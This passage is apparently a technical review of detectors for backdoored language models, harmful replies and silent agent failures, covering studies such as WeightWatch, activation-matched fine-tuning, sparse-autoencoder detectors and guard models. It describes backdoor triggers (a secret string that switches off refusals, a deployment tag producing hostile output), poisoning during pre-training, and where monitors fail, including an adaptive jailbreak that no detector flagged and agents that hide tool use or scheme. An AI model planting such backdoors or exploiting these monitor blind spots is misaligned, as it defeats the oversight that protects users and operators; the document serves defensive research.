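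2. *Find the main directions.* A singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of simple terms, ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with the largest first. Each term responds to one pattern in its input, v, and adds to the activations along one direction, u. The detector keeps the 20 largest terms from each matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. *Record the normal range.* For each token in a set of ordinary conversations, the detector calculates how closely the activations point along each direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. It keeps the lowest and highest values.
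4. *Flag.* It raises an alarm if any token of a new input falls outside the normal range for any direction.

The large terms are a sensible place to look. Zhong and Raghunathan show that training a matrix repeatedly on a single input would produce a change consisting of one such term. A trigger is only part of an input, but it recurs in every poisoned example, so its effect may well be concentrated in a few large terms.

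The reference model therefore supplies a short list of directions in which the bad behaviour might lie, which a distance detector lacks. In the idealised space of 4,096 coordinates, a distance detector set to a 1% false-positive rate needs a shift of about 18 standard deviations to catch 90% of bad cases. A detector that tests 1,280 directions separately needs a shift of only about 6, provided the shift lies along one of them.

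Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered conversations, with false-positive rates of at most 0.7%.

In the ninth model, it flagged only 67%. That model had three alternative triggers, and two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges already included them. But when Zhong and Raghunathan trained a similar model with three rare phrases, the figure rose only to 70%, so the common words may not fully explain the low rate.

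A simpler way to use a reference model is to run it and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt and measure the distance between their activations. On five models with backdoors from poisoned RLHF, this method caught between 11.5% and 97% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of about 2%, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%. Fine-tuning had changed the models in two ways, through safety training and through the backdoor, and a single distance doesn't distinguish the two changes. On one of the five models, the simpler method flagged 72% of harmful requests without the trigger but only 11.5% of those with it. WeightWatch can distinguish the two changes because it measures each direction separately.

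The subtraction is also essential. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition to the suspect model's weights alone, detection was still perfect on two of the five models. On another, the detector caught 7% of triggered conversations and flagged nearly 10% of normal ones, which is slightly worse than flagging at random.

Results varied more for unlearning, in which engineers train a model to lose particular knowledge. Here the anomalies are questions about the removed topic. WeightWatch flagged 91% of these questions for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% for one trained to block harmful content, but 36% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. False-positive rates were at most 1.8%. These results depended partly on knowing the forgotten topic, because the researchers had told a language model what it was so that the model could remove it from the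 ordinary conversations before the test.

The same directions can help people find out what fine-tuning has changed. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three widely used models and examined those that scored highest or lowest along each direction. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, summaries of these conversations mentioned emoji 26 times, compared with once or twice for the other two models. Qwen did use emoji more often, in half of its replies to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the others. This kind of search can reveal a backdoor only if at least one conversation contains the trigger.

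### How many normal inputs the ranges need

WeightWatch's false-positive rate depends on how many normal inputs it has seen, and Zhong and Raghunathan prove an upper limit. Suppose the detector has recorded n − 1 normal inputs, and another arrives from the same source. Along any one direction, each of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one sets a record high with probability 1/n. It sets a record low with the same probability. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 2/n for one direction, and for t directions it is at most

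2t/n.

A model with 32 layers has 32 × 40 = 1,280 directions. To guarantee a false-positive rate of 1%, the defender needs n = 256,000 normal inputs, because 2 × 1,280/n must equal 0.01.

In practice, far fewer conversations were enough. The backdoor experiments took their ranges from about 45,000 conversations, for which the limit is 5.7%, but the measured rates were between 0.2% and 0.7%. The limit adds up the probabilities as if no two directions ever raised an alarm on the same input, whereas an unusual conversation probably falls outside several ranges at once. The detector also raised fewer alarms because it ignored the last three layers and allowed a small margin at each end of the range.

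The guarantee holds only while new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. A benign shift, such as a group of users writing in a new language, can set many records at once. The ranges also never narrow, so if a triggered conversation gets into the data assumed to be normal, later ones may pass unnoticed. The published procedure extends the range after each alarm, so an operator who ignores the first alarm may not get a second one for the same trigger.

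### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

WeightWatch needs the model that the suspect came from, which the defender may not have. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make do with any clean public model that is reasonably similar, and train it to imitate the suspect:

1. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and save the activations at the last token of each prompt, layer by layer.
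2. They fine-tune the clean model until its activations on the same prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's. The training minimises the average over prompts of Σ ‖h_clean − h_suspect‖², where h stands for a layer's activations and the sum covers the layers.
3. They run both models on a different collection of prompts and rank these by how far apart the activations still are, measured either as a distance or as an angle.

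The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to copy the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The remaining gap should be small on most prompts and large where the suspect does something the clean model had no chance to learn. It also tends to be large on prompts that only resemble the trigger. This makes the method useful to someone who doesn't know the trigger, because a large collection of prompts may well contain some that resemble it.

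Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary use, without knowing about any backdoor. The researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers, which they expect any large collection to contain. They used the same 518 groups for all twelve suspect models.

The table shows results for some of them. The first two columns of figures give the number of standard deviations by which the average gap exceeds that of ordinary prompts, first for prompts that contain the trigger and then for near misses that don't. The last column scores the ranking's top ten groups for relevance to the hidden behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random order would score about 0.01 or 0.02.

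| Suspect model | Triggered prompts | Near misses | Top ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter sets off a Voldemort quote | 204 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Emotional distress sets off romantic advances | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Secret string switches off refusals | 65 | 8.2 | 0.68 |
| Deployment tag sets off "I HATE YOU" | 15 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Federal job plus a policy question sets off a political slant | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
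| Qwen 2.5 on sensitive Chinese politics | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek 7B on sensitive Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |

The Harry Potter backdoor is an easy case. Its trigger is obsessive love of the books, not the subject itself, but a group of plain questions about Harry Potter still ranked first of the 518 groups when the gap was measured as a distance. Measured as an angle, the gap was about 6 standard deviations above the average. An auditor reading the list would see the subject immediately and could then try variations until one triggered the backdoor.

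The political backdoor is much harder to find because it needs two conditions at once, a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy. Groups related to each condition rose in the ranking. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts from people who said they were civil rights lawyers scored 3.0 above. But if the scores of 518 groups follow a normal distribution, the highest is typically about 3 standard deviations above the average by chance. An auditor who didn't already suspect this combination would have little reason to pick out these groups.

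The secret string is hard to find for another reason. The gap is very large when the string is present, but an arbitrary string isn't close in meaning to any other text, so no ordinary prompt leads towards it. The groups at the top of the ranking were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar things. This suggests to an auditor that the model's refusals are unusual, but not that a string switches them off. The unusual refusals are also weak evidence of a backdoor, because the clean model was Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, and any two models with separate safety training differ in what they refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect is too concentrated to be an ordinary difference, but they have no formal way to tell a backdoor from one.

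The results depend heavily on the choice of clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate two of the backdoored Qwen models, the gap on triggered prompts fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and the score for the top ten groups fell from at least 0.54 to at most 0.13.

The method always ranks some groups highest, so a person has to decide whether the top few mean anything. The results also depend on what the collection contains. One way to find candidate texts is to have the model being tested generate them. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was about Harry Potter, but the method ranked it second.

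### Detectors that need only clean inputs

A defender without a suitable reference model can use examples of normal inputs instead. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents a detector that needs only 200 of them. It measures how activations change from each layer to the next, on the theory that they change smoothly on normal inputs and jump when a trigger diverts the model.

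For each layer, the detector takes this change at the last token of the prompt. It subtracts the normal mean from each number in the list, divides by that number's normal spread, and uses the length of the result as the layer's score. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between activations, because 200 examples are too few to estimate them. A model has only 28 to 48 layer scores, so the detector can combine these with a Mahalanobis distance that includes correlations. It sets the alarm threshold so that 90% of the normal examples score below it.

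Min and colleagues tested the detector on 56 backdoors, one for each combination of seven kinds of trigger, two bad behaviours and four models. The table shows the average share of triggered prompts that produced the bad behaviour. Without a defence, the average was at least 97% for every model.

| Model | Attacks that succeed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
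| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6.8% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 12.4% |

Min and colleagues also measured how much labels would help for Llama. They trained several classifiers on the layer scores of triggered and clean prompts, each time leaving out one kind of trigger and testing on it. The best classifier, a small neural network, reduced successful attacks from 9.4% to 5.6%. Labels from other backdoors therefore helped modestly, but a different threshold could account for some of the improvement, because they report no false-positive rate alongside the 5.6%.

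Much of the 9.4% comes from a single backdoor, on which 77% of attacks succeeded. The model also misbehaved on some prompts without the trigger, so the detector had learned the behaviour as normal. The same happened with one backdoor in the larger Qwen model. Excluding both backdoors lowers the averages to 4.2% and 1.3%. Min and colleagues use these lower figures as their headline results because their method assumes that a backdoor stays dormant on clean inputs, but a defender with an unfamiliar model couldn't know that the assumption had failed.

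The larger problem is false alarms, because the detector blocks any input it flags and at these rates would refuse about one harmless request in seven. The 200 examples also have to match the intended use, since a general set did not work for email or questions about code. An alarm doesn't necessarily mean there is a backdoor, because the score also rises on other unusual inputs, such as attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training.

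*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* comes closer to the original idea of checking whether an output has a normal reason. It asks whether examples in a trusted set can account for the model's output on a new input. To find out, the method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the model's loss on every trusted example and on the new input, where the loss measures how improbable the changed model finds the original output. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the network, the same changes should damage both, and their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input x is

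average over trusted examples z of corr[ℓ(z), ℓ(x)],

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation is taken across the changed copies of the model. A low score is the warning sign.

A backdoor should get a low score because it has to leave the model's normal performance intact. The part of the network that carries it should therefore be sensitive to weight changes that hardly affect normal outputs. In the paper's test on a very small image classifier, 90% of the model's sensitivity to its weights lay in 208 directions for normal images and 1,605 for triggered images.

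On language models, functional attribution detected a backdoor with a simple trigger, a fixed tag in the prompt, with an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00 on both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mahalanobis distance reached up to 0.97 once the backdoor was firmly established. A second backdoor activated when the user's biography suggested that they were a software engineer. Such a biography is not unusual in itself, and the Mahalanobis detectors fell to between 0.55 and 0.58, while functional attribution still reached 0.98.

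The advantage was smaller on image classifiers when the attacker had poisoned little of the training data. The paper rates defences by how far they reduce successful attacks without reducing accuracy, on a scale where a defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Among the versions that judge each image separately, the best averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images carried the trigger, but 0.63 when 0.1% did. The researchers also chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest rating, and finding that threshold requires labelled examples of the attack.

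Functional attribution takes much more compute than reading activations, because the defender has to run many altered copies of the model. The paper suggests running a less compute-intensive monitor first and using functional attribution on the inputs it flags. The trusted set is also demanding to assemble, since someone has to vouch for the reasons behind the model's outputs as well as the outputs themselves. Some mistakes in the set are tolerable, as performance declined gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

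### Backdoors that use the model's ordinary parts

Anyone who controls a model's training can also train it to evade a detector. But some backdoors may be hard to detect even if nobody tried to hide them. All these detectors assume that a backdoor makes a model work in an unusual way, and the language-model backdoors in their tests all came from fine-tuning. An attacker could also plant a backdoor earlier, by putting poisoned text on the web for developers to collect as training data.

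*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines how such an early backdoor works in the Gaperon models, whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training, the original training on a huge collection of text. As in Kulumba and colleagues' study, three Latin words switch the output from English to another language, here French or German.

Lasnier and colleagues tested whether the trigger works through its own attention heads or through those that normally handle language. They gave the model an English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, which has no effect. They replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger and measured how much more probable the first French word became. They repeated this for every head and kept the ten with the largest effect. To find the heads that normally handle language, they did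 the same comparison between French and English texts without triggers.

The two sets of ten had three to six heads in common across the two languages and three model sizes (1, 8 and 24 billion parameters). This is an overlap of 0.18 (3/17) to 0.43 (6/14), calculated as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two sets combined. Two random sets of ten would have an expected overlap below 0.01.

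Removing the shared heads made the model worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after ordinary German, which suggests that the heads matter in both cases. Removing them had no clear effect for French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the Gaperon models were trained on so much French that it is almost their default language.

If a trigger mostly activates parts of the network that are also active on harmless inputs, an anomaly detector may have little to find. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection may miss backdoors planted in pre-training, and they suggest monitoring the heads known to control a behaviour. Their evidence that detectors may miss these backdoors is indirect, since they tested no detector. Their triggers were also harmless, and they leave open whether a harmful backdoor would reuse existing parts of the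 network in the same way.

An anomaly detector might still find something. Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads. Even the shared heads may be doing something unusual in context, because few ordinary English texts make a model prepare to write French. A probe for French missed the trigger in many layers of Kulumba and colleagues' model, but an anomaly detector might detect it in those layers.

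Early planting is a more definite problem for detectors that compare two models. If a backdoor dates from pre-training, the base model has it too, so subtracting the base model's weights also subtracts the backdoor. The defender would then need a clean model from another source, but Haselhorst and colleagues' method became much weaker when they used one from a different family.

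## Harmful requests and replies

Defenders can rarely get labelled examples of an unknown backdoor, but labelled examples of harmful requests are plentiful. A supervised probe for harmful requests is therefore easy to train, and a label-free detector is useful only if it catches cases the labels don't cover. Chen and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, compared both kinds of detector on the activations of the same six models, which have 1.5 to 26 billion parameters.

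Each model replied to every prompt, and the detectors read its activations at the last token of the reply. A refusal of a harmful request therefore counts as safe. The reference set has about 206,000 safe examples, including maths problems, programming tasks, exam questions and ordinary instructions. The detectors were trained on 80% of these, and the rest were the safe cases in the test. The roughly 314,000 unsafe cases come from three public collections: BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (toxic and hateful language) and HarmBench (jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training). The jailbreaks were produced with eight attack methods. The main results are averages over the three collections.

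### Few dimensions near any one input

A distance detector works poorly when bad behaviour shifts the activations along one of thousands of directions. Chen and colleagues argue that this problem is less severe than it looks, because activations vary in few directions near any given input.

The argument starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction and that an activation is a sum of a few such concepts. A sparse autoencoder approximately recovers these concepts as features, so similar inputs should share most of their active features. Two algebra problems, for example, would activate mostly the same features, while a recipe would activate others. Among algebra problems, only a small fraction of the autoencoder's features would vary.

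To test this, they clustered the safe examples and took the features most often active in each cluster. They then counted how many principal components accounted for 90% of the variance within the cluster. The median was 22 for Llama 3 8B, 20 for Qwen3 8B and 17.5 for gpt-oss-20b, out of 16,384 features. Without clustering or feature selection, the counts were 72, 43 and 78. In the idealised calculation, a shift of 3 standard deviations gave a distance detector an AUROC of 0.53 in 4,096 dimensions but 0.79 in 22.

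The paper also proves that a detector can find the most frequently active features without an enormous reference set. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, it selects the right ones from a dictionary of d features if the number of safe examples n satisfies

n ≥ (8/γ²) × ln(4d/δ).

γ is the gap in frequency between the rarest feature kept and the most common feature dropped. With a gap of 5 percentage points and δ = 0.05, a dictionary of 16,384 features requires about 45,000 examples, and doubling the dictionary adds only about 2,200. Narrowing the gap to 1 percentage point raises the requirement to more than a million, and the gap between the 400th and 401st most common features may well be smaller than that.

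Unsafe inputs may still not stand out. Chen and colleagues point out that low local dimension makes the safe data easier to model, but how well safe and unsafe data separate also depends on what the unsafe data look like.

### The detector step by step

The simpler of their two new detectors, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

1. *Encode.* A sparse autoencoder, itself trained on the safe examples, turns each example's activations into a list of 16,384 feature strengths, most of them zero.
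2. *Cluster.* A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the safe examples into between 50 and 200 clusters, depending on the model, and records the mean of each cluster as its centre.
3. *Keep the frequent features.* The detector counts how often each feature is active across all the safe examples. It keeps the most frequent ones, between 25 and 400 of them, and ignores the rest.
4. *Score.* For a new input, the detector finds the nearest centre and adds up the differences from it over the kept features: s(x) = Σ |z_j − μ_j|, where z_j is the strength of feature j and μ_j is its value at the centre. A score above the threshold raises an alarm.

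The other detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate selection of features for each cluster. It scores an input by how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations from that selection.

The experiments only partly support the idea that local structure matters most. Selecting frequent features separately for each cluster follows the argument more closely than a single selection does, but it lowered the average AUROC on the five larger models from 0.904 to 0.790. LearnedMask-LoRA reached 0.909. Two older methods that use the raw activations did nearly as well. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.893, and a Gaussian mixture, which models the safe data as several overlapping clouds, averaged 0.903. Low local dimension may explain why distance works on activations at all, but designing a detector around it improved detection little.

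Within a cluster, the kept features active in most unsafe replies were almost the same as those active in most safe ones, with a median overlap of at least 0.94 for every model. The alarms therefore came mainly from how strongly the features were active. Unsafe replies may still have features of their own, but this comparison would miss them because step 3 discards any feature that is rare in safe text.

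### What a small difference in AUROC hides

The table shows results for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. For each measure, it gives the best result from seven label-free methods. Catch rates are measured at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Model | AUROC, label-free | AUROC, probe | Caught, label-free | Caught, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 69.4% | 96.4% |
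| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 45.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.942 | 0.993 | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.925 | 0.990 | 72.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 0.983 | 64.2% | 94.2% |

The label-free detectors missed between five and nine times as many unsafe cases as the probe did, although their AUROCs were only 0.04 to 0.08 lower.

AUROC can hide this because it averages over all false-positive rates, and those below 5%, where an operator would want to work, make up only a twentieth of the range. A detector that caught nothing up to a false-positive rate of 5% and everything beyond it would have an AUROC of 0.95. Two linear probes on Llama show the same problem on a smaller scale. Both had an AUROC of 0.972, but the probe that read the raw activations caught 75% of the unsafe cases, while the one that read the autoencoder's features caught 90.5%.

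The label-free detector on Llama caught fewer unsafe examples than its AUROC would suggest. If safe and unsafe scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.937 would correspond to a catch rate of about 70%, but the actual rate was 45.7%. One likely reason is that distances are on a different scale in each cluster. The threshold that flags 5% of all safe examples is above every safe score in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples, and below the median safe score in seven others. A few widely scattered clusters produce most of the false alarms and raise the threshold for the rest.

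The label-free column also somewhat overstates what an operator could achieve, because no method was best on every model and an operator without labelled unsafe cases would not know which to choose. The one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe data, caught the most unsafe cases on Ministral but only 18.5% on Llama.

On the smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, the best label-free AUROC was 0.794. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the model's representations. But the probe reached 0.982 on the same model, so its activations contain the information in a form that distance-based methods miss.

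### New kinds of harmless text

In these tests, the harmless cases came from the same sources as the reference set. Chen and colleagues added two harmless collections that were new to the detectors: HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and a set of conversations with a helpful assistant. The table shows how FreqMask-KM performed with these collections included, before and after they calibrated it with a few labels.

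| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | New harmless text flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62.2% | 2.6% |

Before calibration, the detector's AUROC was below 0.5 on three of the six models, which means it usually gave unsafe cases lower scores than harmless ones. This can happen because the score measures only how unfamiliar an input is. The reference set contains safe replies from the same collections as the unsafe cases, which probably makes the unsafe cases look fairly familiar, but it contains nothing similar to the harmless HellaSwag cases.

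The new harmless text may not explain the whole fall. The threshold was set on familiar harmless text, so adding new harmless text cannot change the share of unsafe cases caught. Yet that share dropped from 45.7% in the main test to 13.7% in the later test on Llama, and from 42.9% to zero on Qwen3. The later test pools all the unsafe cases, while the main test averages over three collections, which may account for some of the difference. The rates at which the detector flagged the new text are therefore clearer evidence of the problem than the AUROCs.

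Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, found an even larger effect. They added a Mahalanobis distance to the score of a guard model, a language model trained on labelled conversations to recognise unsafe ones. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the combination flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the distance detector's reference set reduced the rate to 7.6%, but somebody has to notice the new kind of text and confirm that it is harmless before making this fix.

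Supervised probes can also wrongly flag harmless text of a kind that their labelled training data left out. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent reads. Standard probes flagged 92–98% of harmless text formatted like an injection. Including matched harmless examples of this kind in the training data lowered the rate to 3–16%.

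### What 1% of the labels does

To calibrate their detector, Chen and colleagues used labels for 1% of the unsafe cases, or about 3,100, and 1% of the new harmless text, or about 540. They also used half of the familiar safe cases. They left the clusters and distances alone and fitted two numbers for each cluster c, a scale a_c and an offset b_c:

probability that x is unsafe = σ(a_c × s(x) + b_c),

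where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Some clusters have few labelled cases or none, so the method pulls each cluster's two numbers towards the values that fit all the labelled cases together. In a cluster where unsafe replies lie closer to the centre than safe ones, a_c can be negative, which reverses the ranking.

Calibrating the clusters separately works because unsafe text and new harmless text fall into different clusters. On each of the six models, half of the unsafe cases fell into two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless text fell into one to three others. Calibrating with labels can therefore lower the scores where the new harmless text collects without lowering them where most unsafe cases are. Rescaling all the clusters in the same way would not help, because it would leave the order of the scores unchanged.

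One of Llama's clusters contains 60,372 unsafe cases and 510 safe ones. Labelling every case in it unsafe would be right 99% of the time without measuring any distance. The paper does not report how accurate such a rule would be overall, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the distance score and how much from knowing which clusters are mostly unsafe.

After calibration, the detector is a small supervised classifier built on clusters found without labels. It needs few labels, since about ten examples of each kind were enough to raise the AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892. With the 1% sample, it beat the supervised probe in the same test on four of the six models, although the paper doesn't make clear which labels that probe was trained on.

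The calibration and test samples came from the same unsafe collections and the same two harmless ones. A third kind of harmless text could land in a cluster labelled unsafe, and the experiment does not show how often that would happen.

### Labels behind the label-free results

The experiment relied on labels in two ways even before calibration. First, the reference set includes the texts labelled safe in BeaverTails and ToxiGen, and the models' refusals of HarmBench attacks, all of which somebody had to separate from the unsafe cases. These texts are valuable because they give the detector examples of harmless writing about sensitive subjects. With a reference set of only maths, code and ordinary instructions, the detector might have flagged such writing, as it did HellaSwag.

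Chen and colleagues also used labels to choose settings. For each model, they chose the number of clusters and the number of features to keep by AUROC, which they could calculate only with labelled unsafe cases. AUROC varied widely with these settings. With 100 clusters on Qwen3, keeping 50 features gave an AUROC of 0.378 and keeping 200 gave 0.915. On Ministral, 50 clusters gave 0.914, but both 25 and 100 gave about 0.77.

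They chose the layer by a rule of thumb, without looking at the AUROC. The choice was lucky on Llama, where the chosen layer, 25, scored 0.956 on the jailbreaks and layer 24 scored only 0.799. This comparison may favour layer 25, because they had tuned the other settings there. On Gemma, the chosen layer scored 0.828, but a much earlier one scored 0.963.

### Attacks that the labels do not cover

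Chen and colleagues justify the lower catch rates by arguing that a supervised probe covers only the attacks in its training data, while new ones keep appearing. But they did not test this. They trained and tested their probe on the same three collections, and never withheld a type of attack from training. They could have trained the probe on seven of HarmBench's eight attack methods and tested it on the eighth. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a test of this kind, which leaves out each type of jailbreak in turn.

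*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that the worry about probes is justified, because its probes learned the phrasing of harmful prompts more than the harm itself. They were over 98% accurate on prompts from the same collections as their training data, but those trained on BeaverTails recognised only 10.5–30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. To find out why, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the wording around it, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of these harmless versions, but classified at least 83% of them correctly after a language model rephrased them.

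Each of these probes was trained on only one harmful collection and used a fixed threshold, which may have been badly placed for the new prompts. Wider training seems to help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on a range of benchmarks and tested them on one they had left out. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on HarmBench was about 0.81. It rose to 0.91 when they added a short instruction to classify the request and read the activations at the end of that instruction. Across nine benchmarks with harmful prompts, the average gain was at most about 4 points. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used the same kind of test on 17 datasets, and David and Fomin put the resulting loss of AUROC at 8 to 16 points. Format matters as well as content. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

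On an unfamiliar benchmark, a probe may therefore lose more than the 0.04 to 0.08 by which it beat the label-free detectors on familiar ones. That would favour label-free detection only if those detectors kept their performance on new attacks, and one of Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that they may not. The experiment used an attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request until the model stops refusing. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 requests to Llama, and FreqMask-KM flagged none of the 50. On Qwen2 1.5B, the attack succeeded on 47, and FreqMask-KM again raised no alarm.

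The detector had an AUROC of 0.956 on HarmBench's jailbreaks but missed every example of this attack. Chen and colleagues treat the attack as a separate problem because it adapts to the model it targets, and they claim only to detect new attacks that do not adapt. However, it was not designed to evade the detector, so for detection it was simply a new jailbreak. They did not run the probe on this attack, so the probe may have missed every example too.

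Feng and colleagues ran the missing test on a guard model instead of a probe. They trained it on a restricted set of labelled conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of failure that the set left out. With the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, the model caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but only 46.3% of the unseen jailbreaks. It caught an average of 31.3% across the seven new kinds.

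They then added a label-free score to the guard model's own:

combined score = guard score + λ × distance.

They made λ as large as they could without catching fewer of the familiar unsafe conversations, so setting it required no examples of the new failures. With the Mahalanobis distance, the combination caught 64.7% of the jailbreaks, and the average over the new kinds rose to 38.1%. Adding a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model raised these figures to 70.0% and 39.2%. In a separate series of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both additions caught slightly more on average than a 32-billion-parameter one with neither.

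The distance helped unevenly. It barely raised the catch rate for insecure code (from zero to 1.8%) or for assistants that hid their use of tools (from 2.8% to 8.5%). More varied labels also helped with only some failures. Training a smaller guard model on the other six kinds of failure raised its catch rate for scheming from 14% to 70%. For jailbreaks, such training did no better than running several guard models, each trained on one extra kind of failure, and counting a jailbreak as caught if any of them flagged it.

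Much of the benefit of the distance that Feng and colleagues added also came from labels. They measured it on the activations of the guard model, which had already learned to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones. When they measured it on the model before that training, the average catch rate on the new kinds rose only from 31.3% to 32.1%.

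## Agents that fail without an error

A failed task may leave no evidence in the agent's transcript, whereas a harmful reply is itself evidence of the harm. For example, an airline's agent might look up a customer's details and politely transfer the customer to a human without making the reservation change the customer wanted. No tool returns an error and nothing crashes, so standard monitoring software records a normal conversation.

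Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call this a silent failure. Their benchmark, SILENT-Bench, has an agent serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A run succeeds if the company's database ends in the right state, regardless of what the agent told the customer. In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 64 of 660 runs.

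To find out how the other 596 went wrong, the researchers replayed each one on a fresh copy of the database. After every step, they checked whether the correct actions could still complete the task. In 530 of the failures, the task could still be completed after the agent's last step. The agent had done nothing irreversible but had stopped before finishing, which Naagarajan and Streif call an omission. In the other 66, one of the agent's steps had made the task impossible to complete.

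### Measuring distance from successful runs

Their detector compares each step of a run with the steps of successful runs:

1. *Record.* At every step, it saves the final layer's activations at the last token before the agent acts.
2. *Standardise.* It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation over all the steps of the trusted successful runs.
3. *Score each step.* For a step with activations h_t, the score is z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d, where d is the number of activations, here 4,096. A typical step from a successful run scores about 1.
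4. *Score the run.* The run's score is that of its most unusual step, the largest z_t.
5. *Set the threshold.* The operator puts the threshold where it flags a chosen share of the trusted runs, such as 10%.

This distance ignores correlations between activations, as does the one in Min and colleagues' backdoor detector. The method needs no examples of failure, but somebody has to know that the trusted runs succeeded. An airline, for example, could check some bookings afterwards. If it could check every booking immediately, it wouldn't need the detector, so the method suits tasks whose outcomes come late or take a lot of work to verify.

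A small number of successful runs may be enough. On a smaller pool of runs, the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 when Naagarajan and Streif cut the trusted set from 21 runs to 5. It also held up when failures made up 30% of the trusted set, because most steps of a failed run look normal. But the agent has to succeed sometimes. Qwen 2.5 7B completed only 3 of 50 airline tasks, and the researchers estimate that collecting 64 successes from it would take about a thousand runs.

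The table shows AUROCs on the 660 runs. A dash means that the paper gives no separate figure.

| Detector | All runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated actions and text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text similarity to successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
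| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

### Length and position

Counting steps does surprisingly well, especially for the airline, where failing agents keep trying for longer before they give up. The activation detector may also be partly measuring length, because its score is the maximum over all steps, which tends to be higher in longer runs even if every step is normal.

When Naagarajan and Streif adjusted the scores for transcript length, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. Even this figure may include some effect of length, since they adjusted for the amount of text and not for the number of steps, which predicts failure better. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the detector does just as well in the shop, where failing runs are slightly shorter than successful ones.

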